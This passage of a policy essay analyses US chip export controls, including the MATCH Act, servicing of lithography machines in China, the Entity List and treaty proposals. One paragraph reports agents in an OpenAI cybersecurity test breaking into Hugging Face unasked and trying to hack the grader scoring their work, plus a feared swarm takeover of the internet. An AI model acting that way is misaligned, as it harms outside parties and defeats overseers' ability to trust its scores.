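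Officials could leave a tool off the list if China made comparable ones in high volume. The Senate version defines this strictly, requiring that Chinese manufacturers be able to meet 75 percent of demand from the restricted countries and that advanced chipmakers elsewhere find the Chinese tool at least as attractive as the market leader's. A Chinese machine could be good enough for Huawei's suppliers long before TSMC would consider buying it, in which case the United States would still be restricting Western machines that Chinese AI companies no longer needed.

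The second kind of control would stop nearly all American and allied equipment from reaching Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and any plant belonging to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC or a Chinese toolmaker. An SMIC plant that made only 28 nm chips would be covered because of its owner. The original House bill also covered Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong, and its sponsors named 15 companies as important to China's military-civil fusion. The April substitute no longer lists Huawei and Hua Hong separately, though any of their factories that make advanced chips would still be covered.

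For foreign goods, any American content above zero would be enough to bring a product under these controls, instead of the usual 25 percent.

### The deadline and the final text

As introduced, both bills gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with a possible extension of 90 days. The United States would then impose its own controls on exports from any ally that had not adopted them. The Senate sponsors added a condition that officials must first exhaust diplomacy and find that further delay would materially harm national security, and they favoured "positive incentives". The April substitute allowed 240 days, with a possible extension of 60 days. Baumgartner kept those figures in June, when he offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) as an addition to the House defence bill.

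Recent reports differ on which deadline remains. In late November, Zhang described the Senate bill's 150-day deadline, while the Hindustan Times reported in December that allies would have eight months. Eight months could mean the substitute's 240 days, or 150 days plus the full 90-day extension, which also totals 240. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, 150 days would end on 31 May and 240 days on 29 August.

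A longer deadline gives diplomats more time, but it also gives Chinese factories more time to buy equipment. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. The sponsors expected more of this, so officials who extend the deadline must report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

The bill moved into the defence package in stages. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported on 15 July that senators would include it in a package of amendments to their version of the defence bill. On 12 November three House committee chairmen called on Congress to pass it as part of the defence bill. The conservative groups American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation wrote to House leaders supporting stronger chip controls, citing AI development, cyber warfare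 and military and economic modernisation.

By 4 December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the bill needed to enter the final package. Eastland reports that the three chip bills had changed little and that the package was due within days. Congressional leaders had not yet published the final text, so the deadline, the list of equipment and the wording on servicing could still turn out differently.

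The bill's duration is also unclear. The Senate version has no expiry date, while the House versions expire after five years. An expiry date suits a safety rule better. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* warns that the bill would make chip controls almost impossible for a later president to loosen, which fits the Senate version.

### Servicing installed machines

Supporters of the MATCH Act have reason to focus on servicing because so many machines are already in China. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate tools, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this at advanced factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies still are. ChinaTalk reports that servicing can bring in up to a quarter of an allied company's income, and that some experts think the advanced factories' tools would stop working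 within a year without it.

As introduced, both bills required officials to deny licences for servicing at the listed factories. They defined servicing to include installation, repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. According to Eastland, negotiators softened this in the final package, so that toolmakers would need American permission rather than face an outright ban. The April substitute had already made the same change in the House version.

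The softer wording may still produce something close to a ban. The House texts require officials to certify that a presumption of denial applies to equipment exports and, in the next clause, that they review servicing licences "under the same standard". That phrase could mean the same presumption of denial, or only that the United States and its allies must treat applications alike. If the final text keeps it, the effect will depend more on how the Commerce Department interprets the phrase than on the softer wording.

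ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who service these machines in China are Chinese, and many work for subcontractors. If ASML and Tokyo Electron left, factories could hire the same people at higher pay. Parts would be a bigger problem. A DUV machine regularly needs new lasers for its light source, which come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan, and it is uncertain whether those companies could keep supplying them. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might provide replacements, and there is already a large unauthorised trade in other parts.

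Events since October 2022 have partly tested the idea that factories soon stop without foreign help. American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from advanced Chinese factories that month, but SMIC still produced the 7 nm processor that appeared in Huawei's phone in September 2023 and expanded its advanced production afterwards. This is evidence against the idea, but it is weaker evidence about lithography, because ASML's engineers stayed and China has no equal substitute for ASML's machines.

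If a servicing ban disabled nine-tenths of 340 machines, 34 would remain, twice as many as SMIC's advanced lines need by the estimate above. Owners could take parts from machines that print car chips to keep the others running. The ban might therefore reduce production of mature chips more than production of AI chips.

That order could reverse, because a neglected machine may drift out of alignment before it breaks down, and 7 nm chips tolerate much less error than 28 nm chips. If no Chinese engineer could restore the alignment, a servicing ban would disrupt production of advanced chips first. The strength of the case for a ban depends on how fast an unserviced immersion machine loses its accuracy, and nobody has published good evidence on this.

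### What happens to 28-nanometre chips

China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, according to the Hindustan Times, which opposes the MATCH Act. Carmakers and electronics companies use these chips in large numbers. The newspaper warns that without new DUV machines, China could not make more of them or increase the supply of older memory chips that buyers hope will bring prices down.

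A ban on sales would limit growth but leave existing production in place, at least until machines wore out. Ending servicing could also reduce current output. If Chinese production of 28 nm chips fell by 10 percent and nobody else made up the difference, world supply would fall by nearly 7 percent. Factories in Taiwan, Europe and elsewhere could expand to replace the lost supply, but a new factory takes years to build.

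Some American officials would welcome that expansion because they worry about depending on China for ordinary chips. Their worry is reasonable, but it is about industrial policy and security of supply. Under the safety rationale alone, a shortage of car chips is only a downside.

### Chinese toolmakers

Critics also argue that the bill would help China learn to do without Western machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made this argument in October, though his company makes about a fifth of its sales in China and so has an obvious interest in it. Bernstein's estimates give the argument some support, with Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rising from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. Export controls tightened during those years, but the Chinese government was also subsidising its toolmakers and had wanted self-sufficiency for much longer,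 so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the controls.

Progress also varies by type of tool. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition equipment at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though probably slower and in short supply. Chinese lithography is well behind. In September 2024 China's industry ministry promoted a domestic DUV machine with a resolution of 65 nm and an overlay error of 8 nm, more than five times that of ASML's 2000i. A year later the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine designed for 28 nm chips by a Shanghai start-up, Yuliangsheng, but a machine under test is still far from matching the speed and reliability of ASML's.

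A servicing ban could speed up that work more directly. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein told the Hindustan Times that the installed machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company. It could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle some machines and study their data. The factory has good reason to keep a machine intact as long as ASML services it.

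Chinese sales also help pay for toolmakers' research on the next generation of Western machines. Losing that revenue is a serious objection to export restrictions if the goal is military or commercial advantage, but a weaker one if the goal is safety. Faster progress in lithography gives the leading AI developers more compute, and the leading developer is the most likely source of the first dangerous model.

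Substitution matters for safety because it weakens later restrictions. If a government expects to need lithography as leverage in 2030, perhaps to secure inspections or enforce an agreement on dangerous training runs, encouraging China to build replacements now reduces that leverage. Supporters of the bill can answer that China will build them anyway, and that leverage left unused will expire. They are probably right about EUV, where China has pursued its own machine under a complete ban. Their argument is weaker for older immersion machines, which Chinese factories have kept buying from ASML in large numbers when they could.

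### Precision limits, factory licences and conditional service

The simplest alternative to a complete immersion ban is a limit on overlay accuracy. Mature factories could continue to buy the 1980i, but not the 2000i or later machines. Customs officers can apply this rule by checking a machine's specification sheet. However, the 1980i can also help make 7 nm chips, so the limit would slow a factory trying to make them but not stop it. If enough machines are already installed, a stricter limit would not stop it either.

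A government could instead license older machines for particular factories. Lithography machines suit this better than accelerators do. A smuggler can carry accelerators in a suitcase, but an immersion machine is about the size of a bus and needs skilled engineers to move and recalibrate it. It also keeps electronic records of the wafers it exposes. ASML could supply a machine on condition that it stayed at one address, inspectors could see its records, and the factory made no chips below an agreed node.

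Such a condition could fail even if the machine stayed in place, because wafers could be brought to it from another factory. SMIC, for example, has a bridge between an advanced factory and an older one. Officials would have to treat connected buildings as one factory and compare the number of exposures with the number of mature chips leaving the site. A 28 nm chip needs far fewer repeated exposures than a 7 nm chip, so large discrepancies would be suspicious, although a factory could falsify its records.

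A government can use servicing to enforce these conditions after the sale. Engineers could keep supporting machines at factories that accept inspection and stop at factories that refuse or that make AI chips. The risk of losing service gives a factory a continuing reason to cooperate, which a total ban would remove. The softened MATCH Act could work like this if officials judged each plant on what it made. Its controls on every SMIC plant would remove that incentive, because a plant would lose service whether or not it made AI chips.

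China might refuse all inspections, as it has often refused American ones. Export officials could then deny new immersion machines and servicing to factories they had good reason to suspect of making advanced chips. But they would have no safety reason to do the same to every other factory in China.

### How far the safety case reaches

EUV machines meet the conditions for a supporting control because Chinese factories would certainly use them to make accelerators, the machines have no substitute, and makers of mature chips would lose nothing without them. The safety rationale supports denying EUV machines, servicing and key components to all of China for as long as limits on accelerators remain justified.

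The case for withholding the 2000i and later immersion machines is weaker but still good. These machines make multi-patterning more accurate, and a factory making 28 nm chips can manage with a 1980i instead. That argument works only if the factory can buy a 1980i, which a ban on every immersion machine would prevent.

The safety rationale supports licensing the 1970i and 1980i factory by factory and refusing licences to factories that make advanced chips. It doesn't support the country-wide ban in the MATCH Act. China already has many times the number of machines it needs to make its AI chips, so a ban would deprive other industries of machines they could use for decades, while the reduction in AI compute would be small and late. This conclusion could change if, for example, very few of the installed machines turned out to be precise enough for 7 nm.

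Dry DUV machines print some layers of every accelerator, but advanced chips are such a small share of the chips they help make that a safety rationale gives no reason to restrict the machines in general. This reasoning doesn't apply to refusing service for dry machines inside an advanced factory, where most of the affected chips are advanced.

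## Blacklisting companies instead of controlling items

The MATCH Act would cover every SMIC plant because SMIC owns it. The American Entity List also restricts exports by company, and a listing can cover far more than chipmaking equipment. Under a safety rationale, officials would have to show that a company's AI work justifies restricting the rest of its business.

### How a company gets on the list

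A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides which companies to blacklist, and the Treasury joins in some cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* allows any of these departments to propose a company. The committee votes within 30 days unless its members all agree to wait. A majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal to two higher bodies and then to the President.

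Officials have broad legal grounds for blacklisting companies, though they cannot list American ones. They need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* gives examples such as supporting terrorists, supplying weapons and obstructing an inspection. Officials can also list a company for something outside its control, such as its government's refusal to admit inspectors.

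Many entries require a licence for everything American export rules cover, including goods that other Chinese companies can buy without one. BIS usually applies a presumption of denial to applications. Americans may still buy from a listed company.

Officials can write narrower blacklist entries that restrict only part of a company's business, and they don't need a new law to do so. Since December 2024, BIS's default has been to deny licences for most exports to SMIC itself, but it decides case by case if the goods are for making 200-millimetre wafers at a 200-millimetre plant. Those wafers are smaller than the ones chipmakers use for advanced chips. The memory maker Wuhan Xinxin can receive some less sensitive equipment without a licence.

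### Subsidiaries and the 50 percent rule

A listing has traditionally applied only to the companies that BIS names, so a subsidiary that is a separate legal company can escape it. BIS listed Inspur, China's largest server maker, in 2023. Two years later it added six Inspur subsidiaries, including some that had been a way around the parent's listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. A company can also sell a business, as Huawei did in 2020 when it sold Honor to a Chinese government consortium. The Congressional Research Service says Huawei reportedly transferred research teams and technology as well. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed partnerships with American companies.

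In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends a listing to any foreign company that is at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. The rule adds their stakes together, so it covers a company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. It also applies down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the rule covers the third, although the listed company's indirect stake is only 25 percent. But a listed company can own 49 percent of another and control its board without triggering the rule.

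BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. In exchange, China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule, so it will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts again.

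A safety rationale could support a rule on subsidiaries, since a blacklisted AI developer could otherwise order accelerators through one. But this rule applies the parent's restrictions regardless of what the subsidiary makes. When it first took effect, the blacklisted Chinese company Wingtech owned Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars. The rule therefore restricted exports to Nexperia, even though it had nothing to do with frontier AI.

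### What BIS said about the companies it listed

BIS listed Huawei in 2019 mainly over sanctions against Iran, and SMIC in 2020 over its ties to the Chinese military. In 2022 it listed YMTC over the risk that YMTC would pass goods to Huawei and the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision. It has listed other surveillance companies over abuses against Uyghurs.

The largest group of chip companies came in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) gives reasons for 140 entries, which fall into these groups:

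| Stated reason | Entries |
|---|---|
| Helping to develop or make chips for military use | 113 |
| Risk of helping Huawei's efforts to have advanced chips made in China | 10 |
| Developing lithography with factories that make military chips | 7 |
| Risk of diverting American goods to listed companies | 4 |
| Helping China acquire foreign chip companies | 3 |
| Seeking American tools that could help listed companies make advanced chips | 2 |
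| Risk of making advanced chips | 1 |

Many of the 113 are toolmakers, such as Naura and Piotech, or their subsidiaries. Others supply materials and industrial gases. BIS gave 110 of them the same one-sentence reason. It listed none of the 140 for training AI models.

BIS turned to AI developers the following month, when it listed Zhipu and nine related companies. According to the Federal Register, they were advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. That ground applies however well Zhipu's models are protected against misuse, and it would not cover a reckless developer with no military ties. In March 2025 BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and another developer, again for military work.

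The additions of December 2024, mid-January 2025 and March 2025 total 247 entries. Only 12 of them, about 5 percent, are for organisations that develop AI models, and ten of those belong to the Zhipu group. Another ten concern AI servers and supercomputers, and 141 concern chipmaking, mostly tools and materials. A group of 16 includes companies that supplied Chinese public-security agencies, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. Most of the remaining 68 concern quantum technology or supplies for military and nuclear programmes. The count is rough and leaves out smaller rounds, such as the one in early January 2025 that included Peng Cheng Laboratory.

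DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, was not among the 247, although BIS had listed suppliers of industrial gas. The committee approved listing DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but BIS held back to avoid increasing tension with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). As of June 2026, BIS had not added anyone since October 2025, its longest pause in more than a decade.

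### Why officials name companies

Items with both dangerous and harmless uses are hard to control. An exporter can check the specification of an etching machine but can't see what the buyer makes with it two years later. A plant that makes phone processors could switch to making Huawei's accelerators with most of the same machines. If officials know that a company intends to do this, listing the company spares each exporter from working it out. It also warns small suppliers who may never have heard of the company.

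A listing also gives officials a basis for pursuing front companies. BIS can require an exporter to get a licence for a particular customer if there is an unacceptable risk that the customer is acting for a listed company. An American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to obtain advanced chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

But front companies are also a reason to prefer controls on items. Someone can register a new company faster than a committee can list it. A country-wide control on accelerators applies to the new company from its first day. Philip Luck of CSIS compared the Entity List to whack-a-mole. Listings work better against organisations that can't easily start again under another name, such as chip factories or established AI laboratories.

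The main objection is that a listing usually affects a company's whole business and gives it no clear way to earn removal. BIS may remove a company that has stopped the activity and is unlikely to resume it, and the committee reviews the list regularly. A company can also apply in writing for removal, but it has no right to an administrative appeal if the committee refuses.

The voting rules make removal even harder. Suppose four departments vote independently and each has an 80 percent chance of supporting a proposal. At least three will support it 82 percent of the time, but all four will support it only 41 percent of the time. Real departments influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the difference. A company that expects to stay on the list whatever it does has little reason to pay for safeguards.

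Listing an AI developer can also discourage useful contact. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the Zhipu listing would have this effect. Americans can still share certain technology with a listed company without a licence when working on technical standards. Companies could use that exemption to develop common tests for dangerous models if their lawyers were willing to rely on it.

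### Accelerators, models, tools and ordinary chips

Huawei's accelerator business has a clear link to frontier AI, and losing TSMC as a manufacturer has held it back. But Huawei also sells phones and telecoms equipment. The safety rationale supports an Entity List entry that covers the manufacture of its accelerators and the memory and design software for them, but not one that denies it parts for phones. Here too, BIS's approval of H200 sales is inconsistent with the rationale, which weakens the case for restrictions.

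A developer of frontier models is even closer to the danger, and most of the compute it buys goes to AI. But listing a Chinese developer adds little, because the country-wide controls on accelerators already apply to it. Those controls could explain Zhipu's shortage of compute, so the shortage isn't evidence that its listing worked. The November rule on clusters abroad also applies without a listing, because it depends on where a customer has its headquarters. Listing would make more difference for a dangerous developer in a country where companies can buy accelerators freely.

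Restrictions on toolmakers have to meet the conditions for a supporting control. If the safety rationale supports denying EUV machines to China, it also supports denying specialised parts to a Chinese company that is building one. That argument doesn't justify restricting the company's tools for mature chips. The argument for restricting a gas supplier is weaker still, since nearly every chip factory uses industrial gases and the supplier's customers could probably buy them elsewhere. Officials could control the few specialised parts an advanced tool needs and leave the rest of the toolmaker's business alone.

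A company that makes ordinary chips fails the first three questions. If it later prepares one of its plants to make accelerators, officials can restrict that plant.

### Listing a company for what it does

American rules already allow officials to list a company for obstructing an inspection by refusing entry, giving false information or stalling. Officials can also list an address that front companies use, and remove it once businesses there screen their customers properly. A safety-based listing could combine the two by penalising a specific act and ending the penalty when the company corrects it.

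A company would be blacklisted for training or releasing a frontier model without agreed safeguards, or for knowingly supplying large amounts of compute to a developer that does so. Officials would define "frontier" by a published threshold and update it as models improved. The safeguards could include outside tests of whether a model helps with biological or cyber attacks, protection against theft of the model, and a way to stop a training run that goes wrong. Governments have not agreed on a binding set of safeguards, so officials would have to publish their own before punishing anyone for ignoring them. Because the blacklist rules forbid listing Americans, Congress would also need to impose the same duties on American companies.

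Officials would publish the estimated size of the training run, the missing safeguard and the dates on which they asked for it, rather than the single sentence of explanation that is enough now. Some of this information might come from spies or informants, so an independent reviewer could examine the secret part. The company would get a chance to reply before being listed. Since the warning might prompt it to stockpile accelerators, officials could freeze large orders in the meantime.

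The entry would cover accelerators, high-bandwidth memory and large cloud rentals. It would state what the company had to do to get off the list, and it would expire after perhaps two years unless a majority voted to renew it. A company could accept the safeguards to get off the list and then abandon them, so removal would have to depend on continued inspection.

The case is harder when a company wants to comply but its government refuses to admit inspectors. Officials couldn't verify the company's safeguards, and lifting the restrictions without that check would defeat their purpose. Officials could instead let the company train its largest models in a supervised data centre abroad.

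### Zhipu and Megaspeed

In May 2024 Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish its plan for managing severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. BIS listed Zhipu less than a month before that deadline, so officials using the conduct test could not yet have said that it had broken its promise. They could have waited for the plan, then asked for outside tests of the company's most capable model. If Zhipu had refused, they would have had a ground for listing it. BIS's published reason, military modernisation, would not have met the conduct test, though it may justify the listing under a military rationale.

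The Singapore company Megaspeed is a test case for the supply side. In November 2026 BIS listed six Megaspeed companies and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba because of a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), the investigation began in 2024, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive.

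A safety-based listing would depend on how many accelerators Megaspeed could not account for, and BIS has not published that number. If tens of thousands were missing, officials would be right to act at once, because an unknown developer might already be training on them. If a few hundred were missing, they might fall below the threshold of 758 H100s in BIS's rule on cloud access, and a fine and closer tracking would probably be enough.

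BIS's entries cover every item subject to American export rules. A safety-based entry would cover only accelerators and the servers that contain them. Megaspeed could get off the list by accounting for each chip by serial number, accepting location checks and showing who its customers were.

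## Whether a safety rule can be aimed at China alone

A listing based on conduct could apply to a company in any country. Most American chip controls depend instead on whether the buyer is Chinese, so they treat careful and reckless Chinese laboratories alike. They also do not restrict American laboratories, although an AI system could escape its developer's control in California as easily as in China.

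The best-documented accidents of 2026 happened at American companies. In July, OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on cybersecurity problems. Some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote that the agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

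Restrictions on exports to China would not have prevented any of this. Chinese developers may have had unreported accidents, so the record is poor evidence that American laboratories are more dangerous. But the record does make it hard to argue that the danger lies only in China.

### Why the leader might need a lead

Amodei still wants strict controls on China, for a reason connected to his main proposal, which is to slow AI development. He argues that American companies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage, which names two dangers. One is that the Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", meaning that a system could pursue goals its developers did not intend. The other is that China could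 dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Only the first danger falls under a safety rationale. Chinese drones could threaten democracies even if every Chinese laboratory were perfectly careful, so the second danger supports a military case for the controls.

Amodei asks the United States to keep restricting sales of chipmaking equipment and the most advanced accelerators to China, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wants governments to act against chip smuggling and unauthorised distillation, and to keep a lead "as large as possible". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) summarised his position as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

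Even without the military danger, the argument still has some force, because there are fewer chances of an accident if fewer laboratories can build dangerous models. Suppose that five American and three Chinese developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7 percent. Without the three Chinese developers, it is 4.9 percent. If each Chinese developer were twice as risky as an American one, excluding them would lower the total from 10.5 percent to 4.9 percent.

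The benefit therefore depends heavily on how careful Chinese developers are. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that models from companies like DeepSeek carried the same risks as American ones but lacked the safeguards against misuse that Anthropic and others apply. If so, that is a good reason to worry about those models, but it reflects how certain companies behave, which could change by next year. An American company that released a model without safeguards would create the same danger. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from the controls it recommends, which is a reason to check its claims, though not to dismiss them.

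### How much time a lead buys

In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that export controls and his concern about a race "aren't really opposed". He worried about what would happen if the United States and China were equally matched. A developer with a rival close behind may feel unable to stop and test its model, and a large lead gives it time to do so.

Simple arithmetic shows how much time. Suppose that American developers are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *f* of their present pace, while Chinese developers continue as before. Then

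months until the lead is gone = L ÷ (1 − f)

However slightly the United States slows its AI development, it cannot delay it by more than the length of its lead without falling behind. At half speed, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months. American AI makes seven months of progress in that time, so it is delayed by seven months. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 28 months, and the delay is again seven months.

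Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months, which is not enough. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation. The delay formula given earlier also gives 13 months for a sixteenfold gap if efficiency improves about thirteenfold a year, which is within the range researchers have estimated.

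Preventing distillation could therefore add about six months to the lead, nearly doubling it, without depriving carmakers of chips. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data harvested from its model, Claude, by 90 to 99 percent. ChinaTalk doubts that this will be enough. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and the code a model writes remains visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

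ChinaTalk also questions the assumption that Chinese developers would continue at the same pace if American laboratories slowed down. Chinese developers copy American models' outputs, pick up techniques from published research, and buy training data at a lower price a few months after American companies do. A slowdown would leave them less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own developers without losing the lead, and perhaps without an agreement with China. If that is right, American companies have more room to slow down than the formula implies, even under the present controls.

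The American government may not want to slow down at all. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump also wants to keep the American lead, but that in September he rejected calls to use it to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

### What a China-only rule may cost

One objection is that the controls make the race more dangerous by making Beijing more desperate. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. He writes that an overwhelming lead could look to them like "a closing window". *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* goes further and argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers claim, competition between great powers is suicidally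 reckless.

The controls may also discourage China from cooperating on safety. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai told NDTV that if the United States sought cooperation on AI, China would want it to remove export controls and Entity List designations. He said mutual political trust has to come before talks on sensitive technical matters. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told KPBS that Beijing might ask "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its compute.

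Chinese officials can also dismiss talk of catastrophic AI risk as a pretext. The day after Amodei published his September essay, the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". China wants the chips, so it would have reason to object even to a sincere safety policy. But American officials have given it grounds for suspicion, because for years they defended the controls mainly by citing China's military.

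Chinese officials can make the same safety argument against the United States. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that technology from companies like Anthropic and OpenAI allowed "certain nations and organizations" to find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, which put Chinese infrastructure at serious risk. American data centres use many Chinese components, and China dominates the supply of rare earths. By the reasoning of a China-only rule, Beijing could withhold both as protection against American AI accidents, citing the attack on Hugging Face as evidence. An American official who would reject that argument needs a reason for the American controls that does not depend on which country gives it.

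### Evidence on racing and on talks

There is little direct evidence that chip controls speed up the race. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that China adopted a national AI plan in 2017. The United States restricted accelerators five years later. Beijing has since spent heavily on making its own chips. The controls probably encouraged that spending, but relaxing them did not reverse it. When Washington approved sales of the H200, the Chinese government kept most of the chips from its own developers to protect domestic suppliers.

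China's drive for self-sufficiency has not yet made up for the lost chips either. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, an analysis that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's total computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The controls may be making China try harder, but on this evidence it is still training AI with less computing power.

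Export controls do not make talks impossible, though the record on talks is mixed. The two governments discussed AI in May 2024, 19 months after the October 2022 controls. On 25 September 2026, the day after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The announcement came less than two weeks after the Global Times editorial.

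However, Washington had softened its policy over much of the previous year by approving the H200 sales, suspending the 50 percent rule on subsidiaries and holding back from listing DeepSeek. China might not have agreed to the dialogue otherwise, but one case is not enough to tell. Reporting incidents is also a much smaller concession than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

Hostile language about China may itself make cooperation harder. A 2026 reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites an unnamed study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. The study did not cover political leaders, so it is weak evidence about diplomacy. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls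 but disagrees with the "aggressively adversarial framing". Officials can block a chip sale without describing the buyer as an enemy.

### Belfield's chip agreement

Some chip rules proposed in response to the dangers of AI do not single out China. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) borrows from nuclear weapons treaties. An International AI Agency would certify that a country regulates frontier AI properly, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear sites. Countries without this certification could not import advanced chips under a Secure Chips Agreement.

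A government would ask its own developers to report frontier training runs in advance, protect their models from theft, let auditors see how their largest data centres were being used, and accept independent safety tests. To track the hardware, officials would start with a registry in which every state-of-the-art chip had its own number. Later they would add a documented chain of custody, random audits and monitoring features on the chips.

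China could qualify under these rules and buy accelerators the United States now denies it. An American ally that failed to regulate its developers would lose access to chips it can buy freely today. The rules would restrict few items, but many more countries would have to accept inspection.

Belfield thinks such an agreement could be enforced because so few companies make the hardware. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas the goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He assumes that progress will continue to depend on more compute. He accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that.

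His wider plan is less neutral. It includes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would do frontier training themselves, and it leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. A Chinese official might accept the rule on chip imports but still object to the American-led project.

### A treaty with a limit of 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that AI far smarter than people could plausibly cause human extinction, has a much stricter design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such AI. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP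 to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would have covered both.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. On the assumptions used earlier for training runs, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban. The same cluster could reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so the lower threshold would be much harder to enforce.

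The draft treaty's limit is about 47 times lower than the threshold in BIS's November rule on data centres abroad, and it would also apply within the United States, for example to a university in Texas. If the coalition counted gaming cards by total processing performance, 48 RTX 4090s would reach the limit, so inspectors would have to check internet cafés.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research, give inspectors continuous physical access to chips at first, and put export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. "Inputs" could cover EUV machines, HBM and even silicon wafers.

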